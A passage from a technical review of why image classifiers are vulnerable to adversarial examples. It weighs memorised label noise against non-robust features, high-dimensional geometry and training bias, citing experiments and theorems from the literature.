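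The memorisation hypothesis predicts little transfer across the halves, so the transfer rates of 22 to 50% are evidence against both its single-set and per-attack versions. This holds at least for MNIST, which has few label errors that could repeat across the halves.

But the same experiment gives the hypothesis some support. Between the two networks trained on the same half, 96 to 98% of the enlarged changes transferred, even though the networks differed in size. Sharing training images evidently matters a great deal, as the hypothesis predicts. However, this could be because each half of the data gives a slightly different estimate of the same broad patterns, which would make networks trained on different halves disagree somewhat even if neither memorised anything. The smallest changes also transfer least, so some causes may be specific to one network. All these results come from three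 small networks trained on handwritten digits.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had already attributed transfer across training sets to the nearly linear way in which networks respond to their inputs, so transfer does not prove that non-robust features are the cause. Ilyas and colleagues object that some adversarial examples violate this local linearity and that less linear classifiers are no more robust. The linearity and non-robust-feature explanations both count against the memorisation hypothesis, since neither involves particular images.

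### Does the new network merely copy the old one?

A trained network helped produce the labels in the relabelling experiment. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) objected that the second network learns by imitating the first, a process known as distillation, which does not require perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, applied it to the training images, and kept the 18,768 it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, he had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained on these pictures and labels recognised 91% of real MNIST digits.

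Ilyas and his co-authors answered Wallace in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They point out that their results also hold when the second network has a different design from the first, so it cannot be copying the first network's parameters. It can copy the features, but these help on new images only if they were useful to begin with. They explain Wallace's result the same way. A half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on such labels will learn the same association, which is often right.

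The reply seems correct about the test set, but one of Wallace's smaller examples shows that adversarial examples can also pass memorised answers from one network to another. He gave random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a small network until it fitted all 32, and attacked it at those points. He then trained a second network only on the successful attacks, labelled with the first network's wrong answers, and it classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Guessing would get 23 or more right about once in a hundred attempts. Because the original labels were random, the second network had partly recovered what the first had memorised. This does not explain 43.7% accuracy on photographs that neither network had seen, since the 32 points were the first network's training points.

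In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful in three kinds of training that do not rely on class labels: contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Non-robust features were of little use in any of them, whereas robust features carried over well. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. This weakens the claim that such features are as real as ears or tails, but it gives little support to the memorisation hypothesis, because a shortcut that works on thousands of new test images is still a pattern shared across the dataset, even if it is useful only to classifiers.

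### Attacks that do not transfer

The strongest evidence that the account is incomplete came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for perturbations that would fool one network and no others. His attack lowers the sum of two losses:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the target class t. The second keeps ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting values, at the correct label y. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD made the attacked network predict the target class 99.6% of the time and transferred to a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6% of the time but transferred 0.8% of the time.

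The network also learned nothing general from these perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with them, the new network classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the next-class answer for 75.9%, which means that it had learned from the visible content. With ordinary PGD at the same budget, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. The invisible patterns were still informative with ordinary PGD, but they did not outweigh the visible ones as they had for Ilyas and colleagues, so the size of their effect depends on the details of the attack.

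Nakkiran also built a dataset in which memorising wrong labels causes the vulnerability. The images are the size of CIFAR images and either all black or all white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes nearly large enough to turn black into mid-grey. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. It then failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. The effect required both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

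This shows harm from memorisation about as clearly as Sanyal and colleagues' experiments with a 0 and a 1, and it has the same limitation. Two white images typically differ by several times 0.01 at each pixel, so the attack does not reach a mislabelled training image. Nakkiran's explanation is that a network's output has to change very steeply to fit the wrong labels, which makes the network fragile around other images too. The wrong labels would then cause the fragility collectively, and a search for the few images behind one attack might find none that stood out.

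Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say their claim was that attacks can arise from useful features, so fixing a network's faults will not remove the vulnerability. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations strengthen the evidence for a link between transfer and general features, since networks trained on perturbations that do not transfer did not learn to classify natural images. Nakkiran considers their formal definition of non-robust features vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural images. If he is right, the definition cannot identify which datasets make networks fragile, and the case for non-robust features has to rest on the experiments.

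### How common each kind is

The existence of both kinds leaves open which of them ordinary attacks produce. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this by checking whether an attack on one network changes the answers of others. For each attacked network they trained four more with the same design, data and procedure but different random seeds, and averaged their outputs. Call the averaged output g. For an ordinary image x with label y, and its adversarial version x′ with target t, the measure is

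JSΔ = JS(g(x), g(x′)) / average of JS(g(x₁), g(x₂))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The average in the denominator runs over pairs of ordinary images, x₁ with label y and x₂ with label t. A value of 1 means the four networks' class probabilities differ as much between the original and adversarial images as they do, on average, between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 0 means the probabilities hardly change, and Crawford and colleagues call such examples "adversarial bugs".

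The attacks used 100-step PGD against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and only those that changed the network's prediction were counted. The last column of the table gives results for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method discussed below.

| Perturbation budget | Robust accuracy, standard training | Attacks with JSΔ below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 | Below 0.10 after SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
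| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The share of successful attacks that barely affected the other networks fell from nearly two-thirds at the smallest budget to almost zero at 8/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the share below 0.10 fell more slowly, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

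These shares describe the examples PGD finds, and PGD lowers the loss as far as the budget allows. Nakkiran could still produce non-transferring examples for nearly every image at 8/255, so they do not disappear at large budgets. The rise at small budgets matters more for the memorisation hypothesis because it suggests that the decision boundary nearest to an image is often specific to one network, which robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure.

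Crawford and colleagues also tested whether ordinary PGD examples and those made with Nakkiran's method survive the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used during training. A network learns to ignore such alterations, so an attack that uses features of the data should survive them. At a budget of 16/255, 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples kept their target label after the alterations. Only 3.9% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% returned to the original image's label. These non-transferring perturbations evidently work only within narrow regions, and even a slight shift of the picture moves it outside them.

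Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiments. Ordinary PGD perturbations gave 62.0% test accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets, while non-transferring ones gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would achieve. Their experiment with rebuilt images was less favourable to Ilyas and colleagues. Standard training on these images gave a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. The 2023 paper by Li and colleagues had suggested that robust features alone might be insufficient for robustness. Crawford and colleagues instead found that most successful attacks on the network trained on rebuilt images transferred to the other networks, and they concluded that rebuilding the images had not fully removed the non-robust features.

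### Could memorised images produce the non-transferring kind?

The memorisation hypothesis roughly predicts narrow regions that fool one network and from which nothing general can be learned, and Nakkiran's black and white images show that fitting label noise can make a network fragile. Crawford and colleagues instead link adversarial examples that don't transfer to a sharp loss landscape. In the cases they plotted, the loss for the target label was low at the adversarial image but rose steeply a short distance away in random directions. Around examples that transferred, the loss was about as flat as around natural images.

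They then used SAM, which looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. SAM reduced the share of non-transferring examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, but it did not make the features more robust. The average change per pixel needed to alter them was 0.013 (a little over 3/255) with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. The sharpness and memorisation explanations are compatible, because fitting a wrong label among correctly labelled neighbours can make a network's output change steeply. But Crawford and colleagues did not vary the labels, remove any images or compute memorisation scores, so their results do not show where the sharpness comes from.

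Their measure could not easily detect memorisation, because the attacked network and the four others learned from the same images. If a mislabelled crab creates similar basins in all five networks, an attack that exploits them will transfer, and the measure will count it as using features of the data. It will count the attack as a bug only if the shape of the basin depends on the random seed. Memorised images could therefore contribute to either group, so the 0.2% at 8/255 is not an upper limit on their effect.

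Varying the training images as well as the seeds would distinguish between the possibilities. Feldman and Zhang's networks already vary this way, since each was trained on a different random sample. If an attack fools the networks trained with a particular image and fails on those trained without it, the attack depends on that image. If an attack's success is unrelated to which images a network was trained on, a few memorised images cannot explain it.

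## The case that geometry and training bias are the cause

Some networks are easy to attack even though their training data contain no wrong labels and no odd images. These cases support a third account, that the vulnerability comes from the geometry of inputs with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and from the kind of decision boundary that training tends to produce. If this account is right, a network trained on an entirely different set of images from the same source would be just as easy to attack.

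### Two spheres with perfect labels

The simplest example uses random points instead of pictures. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew these points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point lay on. All the labels are correct, and no point is more typical than another because a sphere looks the same from every direction. The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. After training on 50 million different points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

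The researchers attacked the classifier with a form of PGD that moves a point only along its own sphere, so its true class stays the same. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found an error at an average distance of 0.18. The closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Errors were too rare to show up in 20 million tests, yet almost every point had one nearby. Belkin and colleagues derived the same combination of rare but nearby errors from memorised noise, but these data contained no noise.

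The explanation is a theorem about spheres in many dimensions. If a classifier has an accuracy of p on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean one has to go in a normal distribution to leave a share p below. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one takes as the pole. The way to keep errors as far as possible from everything else is to gather them in a cap around one pole. But when n is 500, a cap that holds 1% of the sphere already reaches to within about 0.10 of the equator (2.33 divided by 22.4), so a typical point is about that far from an error. Any other arrangement brings the errors closer on average. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten million raises the limit only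 to about 0.23.

The theorem holds whatever causes the errors. They could come from memorised wrong labels or any other imperfection, so cleaning the data would help only to the extent that it lowered the error rate. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, with training data ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum.

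One of the three designs always has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary. It classifies perfectly if the boundary lies between the two spheres along all 500 axes. Training on unlimited data produced such an ellipsoid. After training on a million points, the network made no errors in 20 million random tests, but most of the axes had the wrong length. These faults cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker can cause an error by moving a point along a single bad axis. When training started from a perfect ellipsoid, it lowered the average loss but produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps. This happens because standard training minimises the average loss, which can fall while the worst case gets worse.

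For real images, geometry alone explains less. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. An MNIST classifier could therefore be several times more robust without being more accurate, so something other than the error rate has to explain why the ordinary network's errors are so close to the digits.

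### Sixty-six million clean images

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, ran a similar test with pictures. Their program draws a squiggly line in a 60-by-60-pixel image, and the classifier has to tell whether the line crosses itself. The program works out the correct answer from the line's coordinates, so there are no human labelling errors. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66,355,200 of these images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, and showed it each one once, so it had little opportunity to memorise any of them. It classified 98.75% of new images correctly.

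A PGD attack limited to changes with an L2 norm of 0.15 reduced this to 12.86%. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size alters each pixel by less than one step out of 255. So a network with almost nothing to memorise was very easy to attack with changes too small for a person to notice.

Because Kindermans and Staats controlled the program, they could separate two kinds of change. The images that the program can draw form a thin surface in the space of all possible images, known as the data manifold. Adjusting the program's settings moves an image along this surface, whereas changing pixels freely nearly always moves it off. The researchers controlled for off-manifold changes in two ways:

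- They restricted the attack to the program's settings and recomputed the true label afterwards. Accuracy never fell below 94.8%.
- They kept the free pixel attack but trained the network on images with random noise added, which thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked images. Accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%.

Under the original attack, the network got 87% of images wrong. The two controls reduced that to about 5% and 7%. The remaining errors were mostly on difficult images, where a slight change to the line would alter its true class.

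These results suggest that the network's answers for points off the manifold are more or less arbitrary, because the training images give it no information about them, and that an attacker needs only a short step to reach such points. Adding noise fixed most of the problem without removing any training images.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, however, training with noise is a much weaker defence. The number of input dimensions may be part of the reason. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels and kept the attack's change per pixel the same, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. They expect that a version of ImageNet with more images and cleaner labels would still produce vulnerable networks, but they did not test this.

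### Networks with random weights

Theorems that cover every classifier would also apply to people, who sort pictures without falling for these attacks. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that a robust classifier must therefore exist, and that the most interesting cases are those in which training fails to find it. They look for the cause in the network. (ReLU is a common operation inside networks that replaces negative values with zero.) They proved that if the weights are random and each layer is much smaller than the one before, then nearly any input x with d dimensions has an adversarial example at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Following the gradient in small steps leads to it.

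Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended this to much wider networks with two layers. Their network has k neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x)

Each w_ℓ is a random vector of length about 1, each a_ℓ is randomly +1 or −1, and ψ is a fixed function such as ReLU. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. For an input of length √d, the proof combines three facts:

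1. The output is of size about 1, because the random terms largely cancel.
2. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with the input, also has a length of about 1.
3. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the network is almost linear in that region.

A single step of roughly constant length against the output's sign is then enough to flip that sign. For a CIFAR-sized input, √d is about 55, so the step is about 2% of the input's length, up to a constant factor. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) to other activation functions ψ.

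A network with random weights has seen no training images, so memorisation plays no part in its vulnerability. But such a network cannot classify anything, and these theorems describe networks before training, which could remove the weakness. A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that it doesn't. They trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, scaled each image to a length of 28, and found adversarial examples within a few units of most images.

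Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that part of the initial randomness can survive training. Suppose that all the training images lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused. Each training step adds multiples of training images to a neuron's weights, so it never changes the weights in the unused directions, which keep their random starting values. At any image in the subspace, the slope of the output in the unused directions is then very likely to be at least

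√(kℓ / 2md)

where m is the number of neurons and k is how many of them respond to the image. If half of them respond and nine-tenths of the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.47. The labels and the number of training images do not enter the formula. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the network more robust, and both change the training method without touching the data. Vardi and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that gradient training converges to non-robust networks when the training images are nearly perpendicular to one another.

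Real images only roughly fit the assumption that data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, but images also vary along the others. A steep slope does not guarantee an adversarial example. The theorem that guarantees one requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), where ℓ is the number of dimensions the data do not use, m is the number of neurons and d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-sized inputs, the theorem covers networks of at most eight neurons.

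### A preference for simple boundaries

Sanyal and colleagues, who proved the main theorem supporting the memorisation hypothesis, also give an example of vulnerability without label noise. In it, each point on a grid with whole-number coordinates (a, b) belongs to one of two classes, depending on whether a + b is even or odd. The data cluster tightly around the even points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the odd points (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on. The two classes lie along parallel diagonals, so a straight line between them separates them perfectly.

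That line passes about 0.35 from the centre of each cluster. A chequerboard boundary, which puts each grid point in the middle of its own square, stays 0.5 away. Both classify ordinary points correctly, but at some perturbation budgets only the chequerboard is safe. Their Theorem 2 shows that beyond a certain budget γ₀, every straight-line classifier that fits the data has some adversarial error, while any classifier based on odd and even sums that fits a modest sample has none up to γ₀ + 1/8. The guaranteed adversarial error is only 0.0005, or one point in 2,000, so the theorem shows that a simple boundary can reduce robustness, but not that the reduction is large.

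Sanyal and colleagues argue that standard training favours boundaries like the straight line. By a standard statistical measure of complexity, the chequerboard is slightly simpler than the line. It is more complicated only for a method that works with positions in the plane and does not distinguish odd from even. Sanyal and colleagues therefore suspect that networks are fragile partly because they learn the wrong representation of images. As evidence, they report that training on finer labels, such as a dog's breed, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Finer labels leave the images unchanged, but they may also change which images are hard to fit.

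### Boundaries that cling to the images

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training places the decision boundary very close to the natural images. If those images are points on a flat sheet of paper, the boundary between cats and dogs is a second sheet that lies almost flat against the first, with shallow dimples that take it just below each cat and just above each dog. An attacker then has to move an image only a tiny distance perpendicular to the paper to cross the boundary. A boundary that cut through the paper like a wall would be far from most images, but it would have to bend around thousands of them. In their account, training produces the dimpled shape because pushing the boundary slightly up or down at each image is easier.

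They tested this by splitting each adversarial perturbation into a part along the image manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The first two columns of figures in the table show how many times longer a whole perturbation is than its part along the manifold. The last two show how far PGD had to move an image when restricted to moving it only along the manifold or only perpendicular to it.

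| Dataset | Ratio, random direction | Ratio, attack | Distance along manifold | Distance perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 1.87 | 0.305 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 0.849 | 0.152 |

Attacks perpendicular to the manifold needed far smaller changes, as the model predicts. But the manifold has so few dimensions that even a random direction is almost perpendicular to it, and the attacks were more perpendicular than chance only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The results for real images fit the general idea that attacks leave the manifold, but they fit less well with the specific claim that training makes the boundary stay close to it. Artificial images gave clearer support, with ratios of 33 and 18 on two curved manifolds, compared with 4.9 by chance. On a flat manifold with a flat boundary between the classes, the attack stayed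 almost entirely within the manifold, so the leftover randomness that Melamed and colleagues later described is evidently not always the easiest weakness to exploit.

Shamir and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two, and tracked the average distance from 100 images to the decision boundary. The distance shrank in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant. If memorised images caused most of the vulnerability, the distance should have kept shrinking late in training, when networks do most of their memorising. This is a single small experiment, but its result contrasts with that of Sanyal and colleagues, who found that vulnerability grew as a network fitted digits with flipped labels.

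The model also provides another interpretation of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Perturbations that make the first network classify birds as cats all push the images to the cat side of its boundary. A second network trained on the shifted images has to fit its boundary between them, so it ends up with nearly the same boundary. Shamir and colleagues say this need not contradict the explanation based on non-robust features. They leave open why attacks transfer between very different networks.

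### What it costs to fit noise smoothly

One theorem combines geometry with label noise. A function's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope anywhere, so a low value means that small changes to an image can only have small effects. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on it for any network f that fits noisy labels. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions, p the number of parameters, and σ² the variance of the labels that the images cannot explain. Then, with high probability:

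if (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − ε, then Lip(f) ≥ Ω̃( (ε/σ) √(nd/p) )

The symbol Ω̃ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The condition on the left means the network fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, by a margin ε. A network with about n parameters can do this only with a slope of order √d. Keeping the slope gentle takes about nd parameters, which is roughly 150 million for CIFAR-10.

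The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. When it holds, a function with a low slope takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so a function with slope L has a chance of only about exp(−nd/L²) of matching n random labels. A network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) distinguishable functions, so L must be at least about √(nd/p) for one of them to match the labels.

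This result requires label noise. With no noise, σ is zero and the limit disappears. This supports the memorisation hypothesis less than it might seem to, because the limit depends on the whole training set rather than on a small group of images. The error on the left is an average over all n examples, and each example contributes equally to the exponent nd/L². Suppose that labels are +1 or −1 and that a small share η of them is flipped. Then σ is about 2√η, and for a network that fits every label the limit is proportional to √η. Removing nine-tenths of the wrong labels would therefore lower the limit by a factor of only about three.

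The law also does not imply that typical images are close to an error. The Lipschitz constant describes only the steepest point, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a network can fit all its data while having a minute average slope. The law also assumes isoperimetry, which is not guaranteed for photographs. Without that assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) obtains a limit of only √(n/p), which constrains a network very little once it has more parameters than training examples. Later work, summarised in *Does Order Matter* (2026), extends the law to the loss functions that classifiers commonly use. Bubeck and Sellke estimate, with many caveats, that a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time.

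### Crowded features and human perception

One proposed cause is the way networks store what they learn. A layer with n dimensions can represent more than n features if few of them are active at once, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions cannot then all be perpendicular, so activating one slightly activates others. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), networks learn thresholds that suppress this interference when it is small and random, as it is in ordinary images. An attacker can nudge many features at once so that their interference adds up in one direction and crosses the threshold.

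*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that a toy model's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, with perturbations limited to a tenth of the average input length. It treats the evidence from larger networks as less direct because researchers must use proxies for the features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested toy models and vision transformers, a newer type of image network. It finds that the pattern of interference depends on how rare features are and which ones occur together. These are properties of the whole dataset, so removing a few images should barely change them.

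*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained ImageNet networks to perturb images, then showed the images to people. The perturbations had a length of up to 30, while two ImageNet images typically differ by about 130. They changed the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, but random changes of the same length had no effect. Adversarial training had evidently brought the networks' weak points closer to those of human vision, which suggests that ordinary networks are fragile because standard training lets them rely on differences that people ignore. The result doesn't rule out a role for memorisation, since adversarial training also leaves many unusual images unfitted.

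### Do the toy cases carry over to real datasets?

All these results are compatible with the memorisation hypothesis. The spheres and squiggles show that a network can be vulnerable without memorising anything, but the hypothesis is about what causes most of the vulnerability in networks trained on real datasets, and a cause that is sufficient in a toy setting may not be the main one there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* likewise concedes that its own explanation, superposition, may dominate in some networks and be secondary in others, because attacks exploit whichever weakness takes the smallest perturbation.

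The toy results may not carry over to real image classifiers. On spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors. Estimates cited by Bubeck and Sellke put the effective dimension of MNIST at a little over 10 and that of ImageNet at about 40, far below the number of pixels. Training with noise nearly eliminated the squiggles network's adversarial vulnerability but does much less for networks trained on photographs, so those networks must have some other weakness too. They also train on the same images many times, including mislabelled ones, so they have ample opportunity to memorise them.

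This reply is fair, but it applies equally to the evidence for memorisation. The flipped digits and the black and white squares are toy cases too, with far more label noise than MNIST or CIFAR-10 contains. The squiggles network is also some evidence against the single-set version of the hypothesis, because it had no bad images to delete and was still easy to attack. Anyone who expects deletion to make a photograph classifier robust has to explain why photographs would be different. The causes may not be separate, since Sanyal and colleagues also construct an example in which only a network with the wrong representation can fit the noisy labels, and it loses robustness by doing so.

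## How few bad images can make a classifier vulnerable

The single-set version of the memorisation hypothesis requires that a small number of training images can make most test images vulnerable. Sanyal and colleagues proved a theorem that gives a number, but only for data that fall into dense balls, each containing a single class. Paleka and Sanyal proved a theorem without those conditions, but explained why it cannot account for the effects researchers see on real images.

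### A count that holds for any distribution

The theorem depends on a covering number. For a bounded region C of the space of possible images and a perturbation budget ρ, the covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together contain C. Two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so an attacker can always get from one to the other. N is larger when C is more spread out relative to ρ.

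Let μ(C) be the share of all images that lie in C, with η and δ as in the earlier theorem. Theorem 2 requires m training images, where

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) × ln(2N / δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels then has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 at a budget of ρ. Paleka and Sanyal prove this for two classes, and more classes change the result only by a constant factor.

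The proof has four steps:

1. One of the two true classes accounts for at least half of the images in C. The rest of the proof considers only that class.
2. N balls cover the images of that class, but some balls may be so sparse that they never receive a wrong label. Discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the class. There are at most N such balls, so together they hold less than half of it.
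3. A training image of the class lands in any given remaining ball, with a wrong label, with probability at least η/(2N). When m is large enough, every remaining ball very probably contains a mislabelled training image. The calculation is the same as in the earlier theorem.
4. An attacker can move any image of the class that lies in a remaining ball onto the mislabelled image there. These balls hold at least half of a class that makes up at least half of C, which gives the factor of 1/4.

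Discarding the sparse balls removes the need to assume that every ball is dense, and working with one class at a time removes the need for single-class balls.

The greater generality makes the guarantee weaker. The expected number of wrong labels is the required m times η, which again does not depend on the noise rate. If ten balls hold all the images, about 480 wrong labels are needed to guarantee, at 95% confidence, that just a quarter of images are vulnerable. In the same situation, the earlier theorem needed about 53 wrong labels to guarantee that every image is vulnerable.

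Because C can be chosen freely, the theorem can also be applied to a small, crowded part of the data. In Paleka and Sanyal's example, a share r of the images sits inside a cube no wider than the budget, and the rest are scattered. One ball covers the cube, so N is 1. About 30 wrong labels inside the cube are then enough to guarantee an adversarial error of r/4, in any number of dimensions. A few bad labels can therefore do a lot of harm in a dataset with large groups of near-duplicates.

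Newer work on regression, where the task is to predict a number instead of a class, points to the same condition. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, assume that every training label contains some random error. Without an attacker, a method can fit all these labels exactly and still have an error that shrinks as fast as any method's could. With an attacker, exact fitting adds at least a term of the order of

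average over inputs x of E[ max ξᵢ², over training points i within distance r of x ]

where r is the perturbation budget and ξᵢ is the error in the i-th label. The extra harm at x depends on the single worst label within the attacker's reach. If there is no training point within reach, fitting the noise adds nothing at x. A method that may miss each label by a margin pays only for errors larger than that margin. Collecting more data can make exact fitting more harmful, because it puts more bad labels within reach of each input. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

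### Real images are too far apart

Both results require new images to have a mislabelled training image within the perturbation budget, but real images are usually much too far apart for that. MNIST, for example, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For a budget of 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that Theorem 2 would need more than 10^784 training images.

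The estimate is rough. When the budget limits each pixel separately, a ball of radius 0.1 is a cube 0.2 wide, so five fit along each side of the space. That makes 5^784 cubes, or about 10^548, which is still impractically many. A better objection is that digits occupy only a tiny part of the space, so their true covering number must be far smaller.

Paleka and Sanyal tested that objection against the CIFAR-10 curves for randomly flipped labels. If images varied in only k dimensions, the covering number would grow like (1/ρ)^k, so quadrupling the budget would reduce the noise rate needed for a given adversarial error by a factor of 4^k. In the curves, the reduction was only about sevenfold, which would make k about 1.4. Photographs vary in many more ways than that, so the theorem's mechanism cannot have produced the curves on its own.

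Label noise can be harmless in principle, so a sharper theorem of the same kind would not help. Paleka and Sanyal show this with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, whose true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. The training set has 1.01^d points, and any share of their labels may be wrong. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere except at the exact positions of the mislabelled training points. In many dimensions, two random points on the sphere are nearly always about 1.4 apart, so a new point is almost never within 1/4 of a training point. An attacker with a budget below 1/4 nearly always fails, and the adversarial error shrinks towards zero as d grows.

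A CIFAR image has d = 3,072 values, so 1.01^d is about 19 trillion. A classifier could memorise a vast number of wrong labels on such a sphere and stay robust. Any theorem about all interpolating classifiers must hold for this classifier too.

### How training could spread the damage

Trained networks do not behave like that classifier. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, flipped labels raised adversarial error on ordinary MNIST, which has tens of thousands of images. Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some classifiers that fit the data over others.

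They illustrate this with data that lie on a line in a plane. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 1, the true class changes at the midpoint, and five training points in the left half have wrong labels. One classifier ignores the vertical direction and errs only at those five points. An attacker who can move a point by up to 0.001 can reach each error from within 0.001 on either side, so about 1% of the data is vulnerable.

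Another classifier also fits every label, but it misclassifies a T-shaped region at each mislabelled point. The stem touches the line only at that point, while the crossbar lies just above the line, within the attacker's reach. Every point beneath the crossbar is therefore vulnerable to a tiny upward push. If each crossbar is 0.1 wide and the five points are evenly spaced, the whole left half of the data is vulnerable. Yet the two classifiers make the same predictions on nearly all ordinary data. More generally, Theorem 7 states that with a fixed expected number of wrong labels, the adversarial error of every classifier with T-shaped errors stays above a constant, while a classifier of the other kind can have an adversarial error proportional to the budget.

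To see whether networks form such shapes, Paleka and Sanyal drew 50 points in three dimensions. The points varied widely in the first dimension, less in the second and hardly at all in the third, and the true class depended only on the first. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, trained a network with 1,000 hidden units until it fitted all the labels, and plotted its decisions in the plane of the data and in parallel planes 0.04 above and below.

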